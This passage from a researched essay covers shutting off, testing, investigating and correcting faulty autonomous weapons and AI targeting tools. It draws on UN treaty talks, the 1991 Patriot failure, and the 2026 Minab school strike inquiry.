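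Other changes in the final text could affect whether the mechanisms would work. According to Human Rights Watch, it no longer refers to design and development, which the December draft had covered. This matters because designers have to build in a shut-off, since a commander cannot add one just before an attack. The final text also omits the July draft's requirements for predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

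According to a United Nations transcript, Russia had objected that nobody had explained what those four terms meant or how to apply them in practice, and had offered to work on definitions. Pakistan replied that people can judge a weapon's effects beforehand only if its behaviour is predictable and consistent, and can investigate an accident only if they can trace and explain what the weapon did. Russia's complaint about vagueness was reasonable, but removing the terms leaves states with even less guidance on how reliable a shut-off has to be.

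Speed was also a point of disagreement among the delegations. Singapore objected to a proposal that people should remain able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation, because air defence may leave them only seconds. The ICRC's delegate said that users must control the weapon's effects, but did not ask for constant control of the weapon itself. The delegate also pointed out that the clauses on limits and deactivation only required that users "can" do these things. Canada did not regard the listed measures as existing or cumulative obligations. A state that shares Canada's reading might rely on a time limit without including a shut-off.

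### What the November conference decided

The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews reports that the member states gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument, which could still be a binding protocol, and to recommend its legal nature. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate".

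About 100 states supported negotiating binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the conference decides by consensus. Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* reports that the work will run through 2027 and 2028, and that the legal form will be settled last. The ICRC wants the instrument to limit the targets, area and duration of any autonomous weapon it does not prohibit, and to require an effective way to disable the weapon. The transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* shows that Russia had told a preparatory meeting in September that states should choose their own forms and methods of human control. Each army will therefore set its own standard for shut-offs for at least the next two years.

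### Trials of the mechanisms

Testing a weapon's shut-off is much easier than testing how it chooses targets, because testers do not have to wait for a rare failure. They can send the stop command to a weapon on the ground while they jam its receiver, set its clock wrong or crash its main computer. If it stops in all of 3,000 tests, they can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 times under those conditions. They could also test the boundary by feeding the weapon false positions, and the shot counter by installing a software update halfway through.

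A monitor of targeting decisions needs a harder test. A team independent of the developers would plant kinds of faults that the developers had not seen, then record how many the monitor caught and how many shots the weapon fired before the monitor caught them. If the monitor caught all 59 of 59 planted faults, the test would show with 95 percent confidence that it catches more than 95 percent of similar faults.

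The decisive trial would test the whole weapon in simulated raids, with the monitor on in half of them and off in the rest. The attackers would know how the monitor worked and would try to trigger it. Testers would count the friendly aircraft the weapon attacked and the enemy missiles that got past it.

The monitor's benefit would be much easier to detect than its harm. If planted faults led to four wrongful attacks per raid without the monitor and one with it, a few dozen test raids would be more than enough to show the improvement. But suppose the monitor's false alarms raised the share of missiles getting through from 5 percent to 7. Testers would need about 2,200 incoming missiles with the monitor on, and as many with it off, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. An army that ran only a few dozen raids could wrongly conclude that the monitor did not let more missiles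 through.

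## Whether the cause can be found and fixed before the weapon is used again

Stopping a failing weapon does not fix its fault. In peacetime its owners can keep it out of use until engineers have found the cause, but in war they may need it again the same day. Whether one failure leads to more then depends on how quickly someone can diagnose the fault, correct it and get the correction to every affected weapon.

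### Fifteen days in February 1991

Engineers had already written a correction for the Patriot battery at Dhahran when it failed to fire at an incoming missile, which killed 28 soldiers. A fault that made the battery fire at the wrong target could have taken just as long to repair. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, gives the fullest account.

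When Patriot's radar detects a possible missile, the computer predicts where the missile will be next and then looks only in a window around that point, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time since the last detection. When the computer converted the clock's count to seconds, its 24-bit version of a tenth was too small by about one part in 2²⁰, or roughly a million, so

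clock error ≈ running time / 2²⁰

The distances in the table, which are GAO's, correspond to a missile travelling about 2 kilometres a second.

| Hours without a restart | Clock error | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 seconds | 7 metres |
| 8 | 0.0275 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.0687 seconds | 137 metres, enough to lose the missile |
| 48 | 0.1648 seconds | 330 metres |
| 100 | 0.3433 seconds | 687 metres |

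A slow clock alone should not have caused this. The computer needed only the time between two radar pulses, and if both times come from the same slow clock, nearly all the error cancels. For pulses a second apart, the remaining error would be about a millionth of a second, in which the missile moves 2 millimetres. In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, the computer scientist Robert Skeel explains that the error did not cancel because of a change programmers made while adapting Patriot to fast missiles. They added a more accurate way of converting the time, but missed some of the half a dozen or so places where the program needed it. The computer was therefore subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, which left the whole clock error in the result.

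On 11 February the Patriot project office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to running time, and Patriot loses its target at 50 percent, so it could run for only about 20 hours before this happened. Army officials, who did not expect such long runs, did not calculate this limit. Patriot's designers had meant it to move around Europe and stay only a few hours in each place.

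The office released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later it warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but it didn't say how long was too long. On 25 February, the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours and failed to track the Scud missile that hit the barracks, a day before the corrected software arrived.

Writing the correction took at most five days, and delivering it took ten, because the Army had to arrange transport in wartime. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, so a message telling crews to restart every few hours would probably have kept the battery working without the correction. Crews could have followed that instruction without knowing anything about binary fractions.

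### What investigators need, and what war leaves them

The Israeli data existed because Israeli commanders had attached recorders to their Patriots, which had none built in. American commanders refused portable recorders because they feared that these might shut the system down. The fear was sensible when missand attacks were expected, but the refusal left the Army with little evidence even about Patriot's successes. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 percent of engagements. Theodore Postol, who later analysed the shootdowns of 2003, relied heavily on 140 television videos to argue that Patriot had destroyed no warheads at all, but experts cited by GAO (1992) considered such footage unreliable.

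To explain a wrong attack, investigators need the raw sensor data, the exact version and settings of the software, and a log of what the operators saw and did, all timestamped by the same clock. They can then replay the event on a copy of the system, change one thing at a time, and see whether the weapon still attacks.

Changing one thing at a time can mislead them if two faults were each enough to cause the attack. Suppose a battery treats a friendly jet as hostile because the jet's transponder is dead and also because the battery's list of codes is out of date. Correcting either fault in a replay still ends in an attack, so a careless investigator might dismiss both. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, a proposed system for auditing groups of AI agents and robots, use a measure that avoids this mistake:

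responsibility = 1 / (*c* + *w*)

Here *c* is the number of factors that must change together to prevent the outcome, and *w* is the number of other factors that the replay must keep unchanged. In the example, *c* is 2 and *w* is 0, so each fault gets a half, and engineers know they must repair both.

An exact replay also requires preparation. Du and Chen's method requires every message to carry its sender's digital signature, and the replay must use the same model and the same random numbers in the simulation as before. They run one replay at a time, because a server handling several jobs together may round its arithmetic differently. Without those conditions, investigators can only repeat the replay many times and estimate a probability. Reading the log is not an adequate substitute. In one benchmark they cite, the best methods based on AI judges identified the responsible agent in 53.5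 percent of cases and the step that went wrong in 14.2 percent. Du and Chen's method cut the error in assigning responsibility about threefold, but they tested it on language models solving school mathematics problems. It also cannot account for influences outside the recorded messages, such as an order shouted across a command post.

Much of this evidence is lost in war. A one-way drone destroys its own computer when it works as intended, and if it doesn't explode, the enemy gets the wreckage. Ukrainian specialists, not the drones' owners, read the computers found in Zaporizhzhia. A weapon could transmit its records before impact, but the signal might reveal the weapon's position or be jammed.

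Secrecy hides more of the evidence. An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait on 1 March 2026, and the Army's review reached the press in December. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) reports that more than 50 of its nearly 400 pages are blank. The readable parts show that radar did not detect the drone but contain little on what to improve. The Army has good reason to hide a gap in its radar coverage from Iran, but the secrecy also means that outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has closed the gap.

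Armed forces sometimes do not know what software they used. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) concerns a student who died in an American strike in Iraq in February 2024. CENTCOM's chief technology officer had said that algorithms helped to identify targets in that night's strikes. Asked about the student's death, a CENTCOM spokesperson first found no indication that AI had played a part, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those the officer meant. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

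### Repairing a model that learned from examples

Patriot's programmers could find the places in the code where they had left out the new time conversion. A neural network has no equivalent lines of code to check, because training adjusts millions or billions of numbers together. An error such as labelling ambulances as army trucks may depend on many of those numbers.

Investigators can use methods that estimate which parts of an image most affected a network's answer. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues did this with a program that recognised horses, and found that it relied on a photographer's tag in the corner of many horse pictures. They confirmed this by pasting the tag onto a picture of a car, which the program then labelled a horse. But Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that some popular methods of this kind highlight much the same parts of an image even after the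 network's learned numbers have been replaced with random ones. A convincing explanation may therefore have little to do with how the network reached its answer, so engineers have to test it by changing the suspected feature.

Even when engineers diagnose a failure correctly, they may not be able to fix it quickly. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting model was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions, although its stated confidence was 90 percent. According to Military Times, the general who described it blamed the training data. Knowing this, engineers still have to collect better data, and if the missing examples are of an enemy's new camouflage, they may have to wait until the enemy uses it.

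Retraining can then introduce new mistakes, because it may change the network's behaviour far beyond the examples that engineers meant to correct. Suppose the old version makes 100 errors on 10,000 test images. The new version corrects 80 of them but gets 40 other images wrong, so it makes 60 errors, 40 of which no crew has met before. Sijie Yan and colleagues call these new errors "negative flips" and have developed training methods that make them less common. Bansal and colleagues found in 2019 that a more accurate update can make people and AI perform worse together, because the people had learned when to distrust the old version.

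Instead of retraining the model, engineers can add a separate rule, for example one that blocks every shot inside a hospital's grounds. Such a rule is quick to write and easy to check, but it works only if the situations where the error occurs are easy to define. Other errors require retraining and new tests. To show with 95 percent confidence that a retrained model misidentifies fewer than 1 in 100 ambulances, engineers need it to identify about 300 new pictures of ambulances without an error. They must also check that it still gets right everything the old version did.

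### The Minab inquiry

Two American Tomahawk missiles hit the primary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. People approved the target, so the missiles were not autonomous weapons. But old data, hurried staff and AI software were all part of the process that led to the strike, and nine months later there is still dispute over how much each contributed.

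Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's formal investigation began in March under a general from outside CENTCOM. By October it had been nearly complete for months, according to officials cited in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The midterms took place on 3 November, but as of early December the Pentagon does not appear to have published any findings.

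The published official findings come from a United Nations fact-finding mission, which reported on 17 September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime. According to the Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that American forces relied on intelligence that a senior commander was at the site, did not adequately verify it, and acted recklessly. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. The US government rejects the findings.

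Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry described its contents anonymously in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They blame an accumulation of failures. The table lists the main failures and the records that would test each.

| Possible cause | What officials describe | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | The database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst reportedly noted changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to it | The history of the database entry, and who could read the note |
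| Human decisions | The Trump administration demanded a huge opening attack, which left less time to check targets. Nobody from the civilian-harm team reviewed the site | Who checked the site, for how long, and with which images |
| AI software | Some staff relied too much on Maven, the targeting system made by Palantir, and expected it to flag stale information | What Maven received, how it ranked the site, and what warnings it displayed |

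Evidence against the old entry was not hard to find. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) includes a satellite image of people in front of a walled-off school, taken on 1 December 2025, three months before the strike. Commercial images from 2018 show a football pitch and play markings.

Former military officials have blamed people, not AI. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both could be right in a narrow sense, because Maven may have processed a wrong entry as designed. But staff who expected the software to catch old data had less reason to check for it themselves, which would make Maven part of the cause even if it never malfunctioned. The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) quotes an expert who thought an AI error was possible but hard to establish without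 knowing what went into the system and how it generated targets.

A replay with the database corrected would probably not select the school. That would prove that the old entry mattered, but the software or the staff could still be at fault, because a working check by either might also have prevented the strike. The repair also depends on which account is right. If the database was the main problem, the Pentagon needs to connect its systems and look for other outdated entries. If commanders acted on an unverified report that an Iranian officer was present, correcting the database would not stop them from doing so again.

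### One correction for every weapon

Software can be corrected faster than an army can train people. Since Minab, Palantir has added checks to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the checks have already caught some anomalies. Every user can have them as soon as the new version is installed, whereas restoring CENTCOM's civilian-harm team, which had shrunk from ten people to one, would mean finding and training nine more. The new checks might not have saved the school, however, because the analyst's note was in a separate system.

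Carmakers can send one correction to millions of cars. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen their warnings to inattentive drivers, and sent the change as a software update. But four months later regulators opened an inquiry into whether the change was adequate, because cars with the update had continued to crash.

A bad correction can spread just as quickly. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update and withdrew it after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, many of which technicians had to repair by hand. An army can reduce this danger by updating a few weapons first. Six Patriot batteries protected Dhahran's airfields and ports, and each software change took a battery out of action for one to two hours. Updating them one at a time would have taken 6 to 12 hours and left five running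 at any time. A fault that crashes computers, like CrowdStrike's, would appear in the first battery at once, but a rare targeting error would probably reach all six before anyone noticed it.

A radio warning to distrust a certain symbol can also reach every crew within minutes, long before programmers have corrected the software. But some crews will miss the warning or forget it under pressure, while every updated computer will apply the correction. The best response is probably to send the warning first and the software afterwards. The Army tried this in 1991, but its warning left out the number crews needed.

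### Grounding a fleet during a war

Until the correction arrives, commanders have to decide whether to keep using the weapon. Suppose the condition that triggers a fault occurs at random, on average once every *D* days, and the repair takes *T* days. The chance of a repeat before the repair is

1 − *e*^(−*T*/*D*)

If *D* is 30 and the repair takes 15 days, the chance that the failure will recur before the repair is finished is 39 percent. Fifteen days is the time from the Israeli data to the new software's arrival at Dhahran. With a two-day repair, the chance is 6 percent. But an enemy who has discovered the trigger can cause the failure deliberately, and then even two days may be too long.

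Civil aviation regulators have faced this choice, though with no enemy to consider. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, American regulators estimated that an uncorrected fleet might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. They warned pilots but let airlines keep flying the aircraft while Boeing changed the software. A second crash less than five months later killed 157 people. Regulators then grounded the aircraft, for 20 months in the United States, and airlines flew other types in the meantime.

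An army with only one kind of air defence has no replacement if it grounds that system. Maas argues for using several AI designs so that they do not share every flaw. This also lets commanders ground one design and still defend the base with another. They would have to keep enough of each to do this, which costs more than buying a single type.

Commanders can also limit a weapon instead of withdrawing it, and the right limit depends on how much investigators know. If a fault is known to build up the longer the weapon runs, commanders can order restarts. If they know only that the weapon confuses two kinds of aircraft, they can keep one kind away from it or require approval for each shot. The US armed forces took a similar approach with the Osprey, a transport aircraft, after a crash killed eight people. They grounded it in December 2023 and resumed flights three months later, when officials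 knew which part had failed but not why. The aircraft then had to stay within 30 minutes of an airfield where it could land.

Temporary limits need testing too. The order that kept Patriot's launchers on standby after the first shootdown of 2003 contributed to the second one. And if every unexplained failure led to grounding every weapon, an enemy might be able to put a whole fleet out of action with a single cheap decoy.

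### Records and deadlines

Armed forces could start by putting a recorder in every reusable weapon. Powering and wiring it so that it cannot interrupt the weapon would answer the objection raised in 1991. The recording should cover several minutes before and after each attack. For a one-way drone, the launch crew can at least keep the mission settings and a copy of the exact software. Developers should keep every version of the software in working order, with its training data, so that investigators can replay an attack months later. The agency that produces much of the Pentagon's satellite intelligence already puts a standard notice on products made with AI, but this would help investigators only if planners had to keep the notice in the record of each strike.

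Each failure report should include six dates: when the first sign appeared, when crews received a warning, when investigators found the cause, when developers released a correction, when the last weapon received it, and when, if ever, the same failure happened again. A hundred such reports would show how often forces repair a weapon before it fails again, and whether learned models take longer to repair than ordinary code. Crews should also report near misses, and would be more likely to if the reports could not be used to punish them. NASA has run a confidential reporting system of this kind for American pilots since 1976.

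Deadlines for reporting a weapon's failure should run from the date of the failure. The House of Representatives' draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over its Minab report within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon decides when the report is complete. A better rule would require a preliminary classified report to Congress within, say, 60 days of any serious failure, and a public summary once the correction is in place. Every force that owns the same weapon should also hear of the fault immediately. The South African army did not hear immediately when a pin failed on a gun like the one at Lohatla.

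Serious failures are rare, so records of them might take years to accumulate. In the meantime, armed forces could test their investigators by planting 30 faults in ordinary code and 30 in the training data of learned models, then giving them only the records likely to survive a battle. If investigators found the cause of 27 coding faults but only 15 training faults, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Engineers could then try to fix the faults, and testers could count the new errors introduced by the repairs.
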